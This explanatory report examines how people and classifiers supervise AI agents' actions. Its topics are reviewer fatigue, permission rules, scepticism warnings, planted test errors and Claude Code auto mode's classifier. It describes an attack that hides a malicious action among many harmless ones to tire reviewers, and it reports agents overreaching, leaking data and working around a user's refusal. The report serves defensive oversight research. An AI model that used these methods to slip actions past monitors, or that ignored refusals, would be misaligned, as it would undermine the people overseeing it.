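An extra prompt uses up attention the reviewer needs for later prompts. Once the reviewer starts to tire, each extra prompt lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until the reviewer's reliability reaches its minimum. If five such actions are still to come, the extra prompt reduces the expected number of later catches by 0.1, so it is worth showing only if it has more than a 10% chance of leading to a catch. The checking rule for the shop owner's invoices included the time a check takes but not its effect on later checks.

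An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review. When the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer doesn't tire until about 100 harmless actions, after which the attack starts to work here too.

The model uses no data from human reviewers. Turan assumed how they tire, and acknowledges that the result follows from this assumption. The safest shares in the table also don't apply to ordinary products, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous. The model's reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

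### Permission rules written by users

Users could also save attention by deciding some questions in advance. The August 2026 study by Yan compared three groups. One group decided on every action, and another wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never"). For the third, a language model let some actions run and prompted the user about the others.

| Arrangement | Unnecessary actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent, including writing rules |
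|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews actions first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unnecessary actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It was also about 15 points lower than in the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

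Of the 148 unnecessary actions that ran, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 ran automatically, so careless "allow" rules were not the main cause. Before the task, participants had said what they would want the agent to do in similar cases. Where they had answered "never" but then written an "ask" rule, they approved 24 of 56 unnecessary actions.

The rules might have worked better if people had chosen "never" more often. The agent made two attempts to read private data, one for bank transactions and one for personal messages, and neither was necessary. If all 35 rule writers had chosen "never" for private data, they would have blocked 36 more actions, none of them necessary, raising the share blocked from 40% to 54%. But they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, and the "never" rules they did write also stopped 11 necessary actions.

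Yan suggests helping people write narrower rules, for example by allowing messages to one familiar recipient and asking about everyone else. The study did not test this. It covered one simulated day, so it can't show whether people would improve their rules after seeing what those rules let through.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau tested a stronger version in the Paderborn experiments. They told all participants that the AI was good but imperfect. They also told half of them that some errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and advised this half to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

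Participants had sorted the same images without advice in an earlier session, so the researchers could measure how much the advice helped each person. Their measure, *d*′, shows how well someone tells two categories apart, with 0 meaning guessing. Advice raised the score by 0.85 among people with the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 among the others. Peters and Scharlau call this worse performance in their abstract, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so it is safer to say that the instruction showed no benefit. One of the four experiments favoured the sceptical instruction.

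The instruction hardly changed what people accepted:

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |

People given the sceptical instruction gained slightly less from right advice, and this was the clearest difference. General suspicion doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong, so it can lead them to reject good advice as easily as bad.

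The participants received the instruction only once, before 216 images. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a warning that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason also had some success showing people reasons for doubt only when their trust was very high. Reminders may therefore work better when they appear at the right moment and give the user something specific to check.

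### Planted errors with feedback

A planted error gives a supervisor something real to find. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners get a message when they find or miss a planted image, or when they report a threat and the system has not planted one.

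*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that threat image projection makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The method also measures missed errors directly, which none of the warning signs do.

The laboratory evidence for planting known targets is fairly good. In the four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters, and the researchers added 50 displays that usually all contained a target. The planted targets improved detection of the real ones in all four experiments. In the last, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no increase in false alarms. That is a useful gain, but students still missed about a quarter of the targets.

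The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O, but the researchers planted only one of these letters, people became no better at finding the other. By analogy, planting commands that delete files might help supervisors notice deletions, but not an agent that sends customer records to an outside service.

People who got feedback on planted targets found more targets overall, although planting targets also helped without feedback. But in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every search was associated with a stronger tendency to answer "nothing there", probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted errors should avoid this.

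Evidence from real work is harder to assess. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports with threat image projection improved their detection compared with airports without it, but the system's performance data are classified. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Two screeners are a demanding comparison, so this result doesn't show that test cases are useless.

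Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in agents' output and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They cite evidence for this method from baggage screening. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, so the test measured how many people missed it but not whether regular planting would have helped.

A trial would be practical for heavy users. If one in 1,000 of an agent's prompts is dangerous and a company adds one harmless fake per 100 prompts, the supervisor sees about eleven times as many prompts they should refuse. Someone who sees 200 prompts a day would get about 40 fakes in 20 working days. If they caught 20, their true catch rate would probably be between 34% and 66%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious lapse, but not a small decline. The trial would also have to show that people caught more of the real errors,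 since they might only learn to recognise the fakes.

### Automated checks and their limits

Boredom doesn't affect automated checks. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Other actions, such as most shell commands, go to a classifier. Its fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't use it to get an action approved.

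Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from employees' sessions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

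The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same subtle actions that people miss, its real miss rate is higher.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement over running without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its August experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, since the classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers refused.

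A classifier could also make human review easier. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. That should reduce both fatigue and the effect of rarity.

But people can also overrule a correct warning. In the model-review group of Yan's study, the model referred all seven unnecessary actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If supervisors approved the same share here, they would let through about 4 of the 8 dangerous actions the classifier had caught. Auto mode mostly avoids this by sending the refusal back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer method. It involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

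Some harmful actions will get past both the classifier and the supervisor, so limiting the damage they can do also matters. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo an action, and that irreversible actions should need extra confirmation. Agents also have to keep respecting a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.
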